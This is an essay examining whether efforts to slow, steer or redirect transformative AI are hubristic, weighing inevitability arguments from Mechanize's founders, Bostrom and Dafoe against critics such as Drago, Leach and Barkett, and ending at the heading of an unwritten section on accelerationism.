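# Is It Hubris to Try to Slow or Steer the Arrival of Transformative AI?

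## What the dispute is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers any system or collection of systems with large enough effects, whatever its design. Holden Karnofsky uses it in much this sense in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by ability and refers to AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Many people expect AGI to be transformative, though a very able system might spread slowly, and a narrower one might upend an economy.

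Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build AGI. Some people want them to slow down or stop, some want them to build different things, and some want them to hurry. Others regard the wish to slow or redirect AI as hubris, the pride of people who overstep human limits. They think no one can change when or how advanced AI arrives, and that only vanity makes people believe they can.

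### Speed, direction and destination

A proposal to change AI's course may concern its speed, its direction or its destination. Slowing AI means changing its speed, which is when capabilities arrive. If governments capped the computing power that goes into new models for five years, and every developer then carried on as before, the cap would change the speed and perhaps nothing else. Steering AI means changing its direction, which is the kinds of capability that arrive first and the conditions under which they arrive. A government that pays for AI that designs vaccines, while keeping AI that designs pathogens off the market, may change the order without changing the overall pace. Destination is what people eventually build, if anything. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* lists four candidates: AI helpers, autonomous AIs, "supercharged" biological human brains, and no transformative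 AI. A permanent worldwide ban on autonomous systems would change the destination.

Critics and defenders of a technology often misunderstand each other because they mix these up. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that served a few private interests. Many people dismissed the plaintiffs as "antitechnology", as if they opposed progress itself, when their complaint was about direction (what public research builds, and for whom).

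The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks appear in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, imagines humanity having to survive advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI. If AI comes first and people survive it, he thinks, it will handle the other two dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all three in sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if AI comes first. This calculation is right only if AI really would remove the other risks and is no more dangerous when it comes early. People who want more time to prepare would deny the second condition. The argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to slow only AI, because doing so while biotechnology keeps its pace changes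 the order too.

### An attitude and its relatives

People who call it hubris to try to slow or steer transformative AI believe that the change is coming and that it is arrogant to think we can alter its trajectory. They think we should understand it, prepare for it or enjoy it instead. Their view leaves room for practical work, much as someone who accepts that winter is coming can still insulate the house, and it treats time spent trying to change the trajectory as time taken away from preparing.

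Several writers have come close to making the charge of hubris. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", Hanania (2026) disputes the journalist Kelsey Piper's claim that people ought to be able to use very powerful AI to build a world they are eager to live in. Piper's hope concerns what people do with AI once they have it, so objections like Hanania's can extend well beyond how fast it arrives.

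The blog Do the Math applies a similar idea to technological change in general. It compares history to an amusement-park ride on which humanity has only an "ornamental steering wheel." It argues that anything that confers a short-term competitive advantage spreads, because whoever declines it loses to those who adopt it. This version is pessimistic, since the process selects for something other than human interests, and it shows that a person can doubt our ability to steer technology and still hate where it is going.

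Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expresses a milder, related view in a lecture printed in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He presents rapid progress in AI as a choice between exploring the future and retreating from the present. That choice concerns how people should face the progress, and someone who accepts it can still think that people could slow AI down. Not every call to understand and prepare for AI implies that nothing else is possible.

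*So, AI is accelerating. Does humanity have a future*, an online essay about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, uses the word "hubris". Its writer objects to the posture of a master who wants to stay in control, arguing that control "is wrong" and that it "will fail". Exponential processes, the writer adds, "can be surfed, but not chained". These are separate objections, one moral and one practical, and they have different implications.

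### Three charges in one word

Someone who calls an effort hubristic may mean that it cannot work (the futility charge), that nobody knows enough to do it well (the ignorance charge), or that nobody is entitled to do it (the overreach charge).

Futility is a claim about cause and effect, and the relevant evidence is the historical record of whether people have ever held back a technology that others wanted, and of what measures aimed at AI have changed. Judging what those measures changed requires an estimate of their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. The relevant evidence on ignorance is the record of forecasters and planners: how often they foresaw what a technology would do, and how often their interventions made matters worse. Neither record, nor even a perfect forecast, can settle overreach, because whether some people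 may decide the pace of a technology for everyone depends on consent, authority and who bears the burdens.

The charges of overreach, futility and ignorance can each hold without the others. A town that dams its river without the agreement of the villages downstream is overreaching, even if the dam will stand and the engineers know exactly what it will do to the water. If the town performs a rain dance instead, the effort is futile but wrongs nobody. A farmer who releases a foreign beetle on his own land to eat pests may be within his rights, and may well have an effect, while having no idea what else the beetle will eat.

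The charges can conflict. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* reports the investor Marc Andreessen's view that people who push for delay have on their hands the blood of the starving and the sick whom AI could have helped. That accusation makes sense only if they can delay AI. The worry that clumsy steering will do damage likewise assumes that people can affect AI's course. A critic who makes these charges while insisting that the effort is futile therefore has to explain how it could do such harm, although a futile attempt might still show bad character.

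In politics, the charges tend to be made together. Leach analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Participants, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, cast rival approaches to governing AI as everything from infeasible to anti-American. A claim that an approach is infeasible can be checked against evidence, but evidence about feasibility can't answer the charge that it is anti-American, which is about values. Leach writes as a critic of the industry, and she studied how people argued, not whether the proposals they called infeasible really were.

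### Determinism, inevitability and fatalism

The futility charge usually rests on a view about technology, and three such views are easy to confuse. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. The inevitability thesis is the claim that transformative AI will be built no matter what anyone chooses now. Fatalism is the further claim that effort is therefore pointless.

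A parent whose daughter wants a smartphone might take one of three views. If he thinks that phones evolve as they must and reorganise childhood wherever they appear, he is a determinist. If he thinks that she will own one by sixteen whatever he decides, he holds an inevitability thesis about one phone. If he concludes that there is no point in setting any rules, he is a fatalist. The inevitability thesis still leaves him choices, for example whether she gets the phone at eleven or at fifteen and what it can do. It does not commit him to determinism either, because he may think that the free choices of other parents make the outcome inevitable.

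*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the strong form of technological determinism as the view that technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. The weak form holds that society also influences technology, but that technical momentum has the stronger influence. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. People choose first to open the door by inventing something, and then whether to walk through it.

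The inevitability thesis has influential supporters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) quotes and disputes. The start-up Mechanize has defended the thesis in an essay. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti reasons that evolution built the brain without foresight, so engineers can probably build something better, and that in the long run "smart, fast, and cheap" will outcompete the alternatives. This argument for the thesis does not depend on technology having an inner logic. Even if it is right, it does not establish when the better system will arrive, and a delay of thirty years would be consistent with it.

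Critics answer that talk of inevitability serves the people who engage in it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a narrative in which technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as certain and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the portrayal of technical advance as practically a law of nature, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) traces this impression to particular wording, such as an AI executive's talk of "compounding" progress. These are findings about rhetoric, and a claim that is convenient for the person making it can still be true. They justify examining the inevitability thesis closely, but not yet rejecting it.

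### The parties

The main positions are these:

- Accelerationists think that the technological and economic process should, or will, intensify, and that nobody should restrain it. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022, favours the fastest possible AI progress.
- Unconditional accelerationists (u/acc) think that the process has no human driver and that political action cannot direct it.
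- Technolibertarians want technology to develop through free experiment and markets, without central direction.
- Decelerationists, a name that mostly their opponents use, want to slow, pause or stop AI development. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause; Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, calls for curbs as soon as possible.
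- Advocates of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order.
- The "normal technology" school, after the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects determinism, expects slow change and stresses the part that institutions play in shaping it.

The belief that AI's course is fixed does not correspond neatly to any of these. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), those who fear extinction, accelerationists and some academic critics all present AI's path as predetermined, but the first group concludes that control should be centralised, the second that AI should not be regulated, and the third that reform is futile. This description is too sweeping for those who fear extinction, because anyone who campaigns for a pause has to believe that the path can change.

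### A quarrel about technology in general

Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things, but as noted in Asterisk, they agree that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that AI is among the technologies that matter most to it. Little of this comes from inspecting an AI system. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine such underlying beliefs. They set aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask why experts disagree over whether it will transform society. They attribute the disagreement to different philosophies of history.

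They sort the experts into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and split each camp by how certain its members claim to be. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that people could be surer of it than of the technical processes that would bring it about. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but think the transformationalists use the wrong models. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimates of AI's impact to ten years.

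Only the strong transformationalists make the claims that the inevitability thesis needs. The strong skeptics support something like the ignorance charge, but if nobody can foresee the long-run course of technology, that is a problem for anyone who claims to know the course is fixed as well as for those who want to steer it.

Three questions divide the camps, according to Fisher and Severini. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did. The second is how long a period a forecaster may reason over. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws his trend from the Big Bang onward, while most economists work with decades. The third is whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. For this question they offer a simple model in which new ideas compete with bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further ideas. If bottlenecks grow faster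 than innovations, progress stagnates; if the two grow at the same rate, growth is steady; if innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating.

The long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows why data alone have not settled this last question. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but he thinks that successive technologies together produce endless exponential growth. Modis thinks that the combined growth is also an S-curve, and that we are in the middle of it. The standard formula for an S-curve is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is approximately L × e^(k(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. Early observations therefore fit both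 theories, and each man relies on his view of history to choose between them.

Neither side has a good forecasting record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population; Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and rising. To his credit, Modis had described his number as notional, but it was still wrong.

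Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that the answers to all three questions are beyond scientific proof. That seems too strong for the question about innovation. They cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is a measurement of bottlenecks and counts against the transformationalists. If AI systems took over a growing share of research, the same kind of measurement could support them instead. Fisher and Severini also concede that some limits of AI, such as its need for training data, may belong only to current methods. So facts about AI systems do bear on the dispute, though people interpret them through their prior beliefs about technology.

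One of those beliefs, that AGI is inevitable, may help to make itself true. Vinge argued in 1993 that the prize for building superintelligence first is so large that people will stop at nothing to win it. Fisher and Severini argue instead that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Jedlička gives the textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If Fisher and Severini are right, the outcome depends on people's choices, which contradicts the inevitability thesis as worded. But a single competitor may be unable to change the outcome alone, just as one depositor cannot stop a bank run by leaving his own savings in the bank.

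## The view that AI's course is already fixed

The start-up Mechanize wants to automate the entire economy. *The future of AI is already written*, by its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares humanity to a stream that runs into a valley and reaches the floor despite any barriers in its way. It argues that companies have no real choice between AI tools that help people work and autonomous agents that replace them. In the founders' view, somebody will build the agents because they will be so much more useful, and a company can only decide whether to bring them sooner or wait for others to do it.

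### The argument, premise by premise

The founders borrow the idea of a tech tree, a diagram showing which inventions make others possible. People couldn't build telescopes until they knew how to grind lenses, or electric lights until they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, and offer two kinds of evidence.

One kind of evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. As a recent case, the founders infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing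 power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist.

The other kind of evidence is convergence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, cotton clothing, money, tax bureaucracies, hereditary nobles and standing armies. The founders compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same parts. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies at a given stage of development must arrive at.

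The founders argue that attempts to refuse a technology fail when it quickly gives its adopters a large advantage they cannot get any other way, and they cite nuclear weapons and strong encryption. They note that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but it had coal, oil, gas and dams to use instead. They set human cloning aside because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

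They see AI as one of the technologies that nobody can refuse. A machine can in principle do any task, they argue, so a country that declines advanced AI will fall far behind. Tools that assist workers will not satisfy demand for long. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They apply the same reasoning to virtually every job, and so expect nearly all jobs to disappear.

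The founders concede more than their title suggests. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They deny that people can change where technology ends up, and mostly deny that people can change the path it takes, since they expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. But they allow that people can affect the speed, so someone could accept every premise and still campaign for a ten-year pause. The founders seem to recognise this, because they finish with a separate argument that full automation is desirable and that delay would deprive people of medical cures and material abundance.

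### A conjecture without a date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier stated a more careful version of the claim about the valley floor in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* words it more broadly, to cover every capability the laws of physics allow, and that version is harder to defend.

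Bostrom's reason is that a neglected technology gets easier to develop. If governments refuse to fund a certain machine for fifty years, computers, materials and scientific understanding will still improve for other reasons, until a small group can build the machine in a few months or reach the same capability another way. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to ban advanced AI permanently. If chips and algorithms keep improving, the banned system becomes cheaper to build every year, and the ban has to become stricter to have the same effect.

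He also explains how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though other research continued. A lasting ban on one kind of AI would be an example. The conjecture therefore amounts to a bet that no such ban will last, and restating it doesn't refute someone who doubts that. The conjecture is also conditional on research in general continuing, so it would predict nothing if research stopped, through catastrophe or by choice.

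It also doesn't specify a date. Bostrom observes that the end of a process can be more predictable than its middle. For example, a traveller's location may be hard to predict one hour into a journey but easy to predict after five, when she will have arrived. This is a good answer to people who think long-range prediction is always hopeless, but it doesn't help predict whether transformative AI will arrive in 2030 or 2130.

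Bostrom is much less of a determinist than Mechanize's founders. He thinks his view allows that, if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. He says the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, the laws and customs around them, chance and people's choices. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This matters for the founders' last step, from the claim that somebody will build agents able to do every job to the claim that agents will do virtually every job. The second claim needs further premises about prices, laws and what customers want, which an example about cleaning rooms does not supply.

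### Competition as the mechanism

The inevitability thesis needs a mechanism, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a candidate in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and military power, and some adopt a technology that makes them stronger, whether or not they foresee what it will do to them. Those societies grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while societies that declined the technology shrink, lose wars or adopt it later. Eventually most surviving societies have the technology, even if nobody wanted that result.

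Dafoe uses the idea to reconcile two groups of scholars. Those who study a single invention closely tend to find negotiation, accident and choice, while those who study change across centuries and continents tend to find a pattern that nobody chose. He argues that both can be right because the answer depends largely on the scale of analysis. For example, a village may decide for itself whether to have a mill, but mills may still spread across the region whatever it decides.

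Competitive pressure to adopt a technology depends on how large its advantage is and how quickly that advantage arrives. Suppose two countries start level, and one adopts a technology that raises its yearly growth from 1 to 3 per cent while the other refuses it. After ten years the adopter's economy is about 22 per cent larger, a gap that a rich country might accept. If the technology raises growth to 21 per cent instead, the adopter's economy is about six times as large after ten years, and refusal looks like conceding the competition. The founders expect something closer to the second case. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly, as the "normal technology" school does, should think the pressure weaker and refusal easier to sustain.

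Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* also supports the idea that competition matters. They argue that the structure of the international system determines how intensely states compete, and that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of new technology. If so, the pace of adoption is not fixed, because it depends on how threatened governments feel, and diplomacy can change that. Their argument is about adoption, and they note that most states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, so it applies more directly to the many countries that will buy AI than to the few that are inventing it.

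Dafoe's mechanism assumes that rivals can't bind one another. A state that gives up a weapon alone puts itself at risk, but if every state gives it up and each can check on the others, none gains an advantage from the others' restraint. The mechanism explains why such agreements are hard to reach and keep, but it doesn't settle whether they are possible. It also assumes that rivals are in contact with one another, since an island that no ship visits can do without gunpowder indefinitely.

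### What simultaneous discovery shows

If two people who have never met invent the telephone in the same month, its invention seems inevitable. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed many such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton, whom Mechanize's founders quote, went further. He thought that scientific discoveries were usually made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation.

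The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, and later the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, considered how many multiples chance alone would produce. Suppose there are a thousand possible discoveries and a thousand successful searches, and each search lands on a discovery at random, whether or not someone has already made it. The average is one success per discovery, but some discoveries get two or three and others get none. The Poisson distribution describes how many successes each discovery gets. If the average is μ, the probability that a particular discovery gets exactly k successes is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

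With μ = 1, the chance of no success is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The chance of exactly one is the same. That leaves 26 per cent of discoveries that people make more than once. Other averages give the following results:

| Average successes per discovery (μ) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
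| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

A list of multiples, however long, does not prove that discoveries are inevitable, because a historian cannot list the discoveries that nobody made. In the second row, she sees only the 63 per cent of possible discoveries that somebody made, and about two in five of those are multiples. She might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable, although more than a third of the possible ones are missing. Even Merton's strong claim is consistent with many missed discoveries. For multiples to outnumber single discoveries, μ has to exceed about 1.26, and at that level about 28 per cent of possible discoveries still go unmade.

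This does not refute the completion conjecture, because the percentages describe a limited period. If people go on searching at the same rate for three such periods, μ rises from 1 to 3 and the share of discoveries still missing falls to 5 per cent. With enough time, it approaches zero. The model thus supports something like the founders' view of where technology ends up, but how fast it gets there depends on effort. If a field produces a given discovery once every ten years on average, halving the effort doubles the expected wait to twenty years. Governments and companies can change the amount of effort through funding, hiring, and the price and availability of computer chips.

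The same arithmetic shows why one laboratory's restraint may achieve little. Suppose that five equally able laboratories are looking for the same breakthrough and that each contributes 1 to the average over some period, so that μ = 5. The chance that none of them succeeds in that period is about 0.7 per cent. If one gives up, the chance rises to 1.8 per cent and the expected wait grows by a quarter. If all five halve their effort, the chance rises to about 8 per cent and the expected wait doubles. This has a much larger effect than one laboratory giving up, but it would still probably only postpone the breakthrough.

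These figures depend on assumptions that AI research does not satisfy. The model treats discoveries as equally easy and searches as independent. But people look hardest for what they expect to be valuable, which raises μ for advanced AI well above the average for science. Laboratories also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so one laboratory's decision to publish a method can raise everyone's chances. The founders' GPT-4 example has a related weakness, in that it treats the computing power available in 2020 as a prerequisite that was met on its own, although it existed because people had spent money on chips.

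### The unused wheel

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, wrote a point-by-point reply called *Technocalvinism*. He named the founders' view after the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. Drago thinks the view treats technology as the only thing that matters in history and leaves people blameless for what they build. His historical objections are better than this label, because the founders do not quite say what he attributes to them. They describe the future as fixed "to a first approximation" by physical constraints and economic incentives together.

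Drago's main example is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on children's toys, but nobody there used them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. (Steep or soft ground may also have made carts less worthwhile than they were in Spain.) He also cites a geared device for tracking the heavens, which the Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, and large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state bureaucracy.

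*No True Scotland*, an essay that collects such cases, similarly suggests that the workable branches of the tech tree are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume", though not unlimited. It also raises the question of how much premodern examples reveal about technology today.

The examples count strongly against the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. The Greek device went unmatched for some fifteen centuries, and the Aztecs had the idea of the wheel but did not put it to practical use. The examples also weaken the argument from convergence, which depends on a list of similarities between the Spanish and the Aztecs. The same 10,000 years that produced tax collectors in both societies left the Aztecs without steel, guns or ocean-going ships, and far behind the Spanish in military technology.

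Drago's cases are weaker evidence against the claim about AI. The societies that went without the wheel had no neighbours who used it, so they did not lose out to competitors. The companies and governments that might build transformative AI watch each other constantly. The cases fit Dafoe's mechanism quite well, since it should fail when societies are isolated.

Drago expects determinists to reply that these developments only needed more time, since the state did spread eventually and engineers did recover Roman concrete. He calls this reply unfalsifiable, because no possible observation could count against it, and adds that spreading a technology is different from inventing it. If no Roman had ever made the concrete, nobody would know that anything was missing. He makes the same complaint about the premise on refusal, because if people give up a technology, the determinist can always say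 that it must not have offered a decisive advantage.

The complaint is fair when the determinist judges a technology's advantage only after seeing whether people adopted it, but the judgement can be made beforehand. Someone could ask military planners and economists today which technologies would give quick and overwhelming advantages, then check in thirty years whether anyone had managed to do without them. The founders partly meet this standard on cloning, because they give a reason that others can examine, namely that its benefits are slow to arrive. But they have not said how large or how quick an advantage must be to make refusal impossible. Until they do, they can explain away almost any counterexample.

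Drago also argues that people have changed the order in which technologies arrive. His examples include renewable energy and the American moon landing, which came long before any market would have paid for it. The landing shows that a government can advance one branch of technology by decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies arrive in "roughly the same order". It doesn't show that people can escape competitive pressure, because competition with the Soviet Union drove the programme.

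Drago's most relevant example is AI itself. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Drago concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. He may be right, but his evidence is that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020, which doesn't show how much of the change those choices caused. Forecasts can also shrink because the forecasters were wrong about how hard the problem was. The founders would say that another laboratory would have found the transformer soon afterwards, and neither side has evidence to settle the question.

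Drago makes a limited case against the final premise, that replacing workers will always beat assisting them. Assistive AI is more useful at present, as the founders agree. It has more potential customers, because individuals outnumber firms, and wide use tends to make a technology cheaper and better. People whose jobs are at risk will also pay for tools that keep them employed. But they can pay only while they have incomes, so he thinks the attempt to build these tools has to come early, and he admits he can't guarantee it will succeed. His company builds assistive AI, so he has a commercial interest in his answer, as the founders have in theirs. Neither side has shown which kind of system will win in the long run, so the founders' claim of inevitability rests here on a business forecast.

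### Individuals and glaciers

Another objection to the founders is based on how much one person's decision can matter. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. According to this objection, if single decisions can matter this much, history must branch repeatedly, and small differences will add up to very different technological futures.

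The examples prove that individuals can affect whether civilisation survives, but not which technologies a surviving civilisation develops, and Bostrom's conjecture already excludes the case in which research ends. Petrov mattered because nobody else was placed to make his decision. Inventors usually have substitutes, as the cases of simultaneous discovery suggest. If Bell had fallen ill in February 1876, Gray would have had a telephone. Small differences can also cancel out, as when raindrops take different paths into the same river. Whether people in AI research are more like Petrov or more like Bell is a factual question. If one laboratory has a long lead, its directors may be more like Petrov when they must decide whether to release a system.

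The history of printing is better evidence for contingency. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese writing requires thousands of characters, and the invention changed much less there than in Europe, where printers needed only a small alphabet. Determinists can cite the double invention in their favour, but movable type's different effects in China and Europe count against the further idea that a technology's effects on society are also fixed.

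The founders' most sympathetic critic also disagrees with them on this point. In *Water Above the Ocean*, this self-described technodeterminist accepts that the way a society produces things helps a lot to explain what it is like. Rice, for example, needs shared irrigation and so encourages larger groups to coordinate, while wheat suits family farms. But the critic uses the founders' own metaphor to argue against them. A great deal of the world's water sits above the lowest point it could reach, in clouds, mountain lakes, and ice that has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is a crime to insult.

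The critic's more important point is that even if an outcome is fixed, people can still affect how it comes about. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A historian might object that these countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison still shows why effort would not be pointless. The critic fears automation for a determinist reason, which is that governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may have little incentive to treat them well. The critic wants life-saving technology to spread quickly and does not want the United States to stop alone, but thinks that those who speed AI up should defend the risks openly and not pose as "innocent agents of gravity".

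### Why recruit for the inevitable?

The founders end by inviting readers to help "accelerate the inevitable" and advertising jobs for software engineers. Drago argues that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt, and Calvin preached constantly to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. Drago's explanation for the founders' appeal is that AI companies are short of talent. Meta reportedly raised its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A belief in inevitability helps companies recruit people who might otherwise have scruples about the work.

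This fails as a charge of inconsistency. A person can believe that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner. Marx thought that a society could not skip the stages of its development but could shorten the birth pangs, and Calvinists have usually held that God works through preaching. A company may also hire just to make money, as a baker may stay in business knowing that the town would get its bread from someone else if he closed. The founders say openly that speed is the one thing they can choose.

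Drago's observation is more damaging to fatalism. If hiring a few more engineers can bring full automation forward, then engineers who decline the job can delay it, at least slightly. If the number of people able to advance the field is as small as he says, their decisions matter more than those of most workers. It is inconsistent to tell a recruit that his work will speed up the future while telling a protester that her work will have no effect on it. Whether "someone else will build it" excuses the recruit is a moral question, separate from the forecast. Drago's account of why the belief appeals to people is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what recruits think.

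### What talk of inevitability does

The suspicion that a belief in inevitability fulfils itself is older than Fisher and Severini's work. *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), an MIT Technology Review column that makes an argument but reports no study, warned that people who could have shaped the use of technology in schools, clinics and workplaces would not bother if they thought its course was settled. It says prophecy appeals to prophets because it brings lecture fees and book contracts, and to their audiences because a settled future is comforting. It also claims that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago. If that is right, commercial power decided how refrigerators worked, but every kitchen would have ended up with one either way.

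Dotson (2015) treats technological determinism as a habit of mind that obstructs democratic control over technology, and asks how everyday experience leads citizens to think that certain technologies are unavoidable. Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, replied with a commentary on power and on method in the social sciences. The issue between them matters because better arguments might rouse citizens whose passivity comes from their beliefs, but changing beliefs will achieve less if citizens are passive for lack of power.

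Leach sorted the testimony from the Senate's AI hearings, statement by statement, into common themes. She found industry witnesses invoking, and senators taking up, three themes: AI's inevitability, its enormous benefits and its importance to American values. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Sam Altman spoke as if OpenAI's only choices were to release its technology gradually or to build it in secret and release it all at once, omitting the option of not building it. Leach also notices that the industry contradicts itself when it presents AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that all but the lightest regulation would stifle it.

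Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability directly affects how senators see their role, but her method can't establish that. She uses representative quotations to show that witnesses and senators said similar things. She doesn't count how often each theme appeared or compare senators' views before and after they heard the testimony. The order of her examples also raises doubt about who influenced whom, since Booker made his remark about the genie at the first hearing and Dally made his at the third. Senators may have brought the idea with them from the press, earlier lobbying or their own judgement. Blumenthal's remark may also have been an ordinary political forecast by someone who knew how hard it is to pass a law.

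Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studies the people who produce this language by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording and omissions make some arrangements seem natural. He finds the same devices in both essays, though Amodei's is about ten times as long. Each writer distances himself from hype but then makes sweeping predictions, concedes risks without letting them limit those predictions, and describes a future in which firms like his are indispensable. Each also makes AGI seem the next step in a long historical progression. Altman describes a "path to the Intelligence Age" that follows the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and he sums up years of contested research and investment as "deep learning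 worked".

Barkett's reading of Altman is persuasive, but his reading of Amodei is less so on this point. The passage he relies on says that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That is a hedged claim about politics, not about whether AGI must arrive. Two essays are also a small sample. Because Barkett did not compare them with essays by people outside the industry, he can't tell whether the devices come from the position of an AI company or are common in hopeful writing about the future.

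Barkett acknowledges that his method reveals nothing about how readers respond, and this gap affects the whole charge. A researcher could give one group a text that presents advanced AI as inevitable and another group the same facts without that framing, then ask both whether they would support a pause, stricter rules or more spending on preparation. Some readers might give up, as the 1998 column predicted. Others might demand stricter rules, just as people who live below a volcano want a better evacuation plan.

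## Accelerationism: from "nobody can steer" to "go faster"

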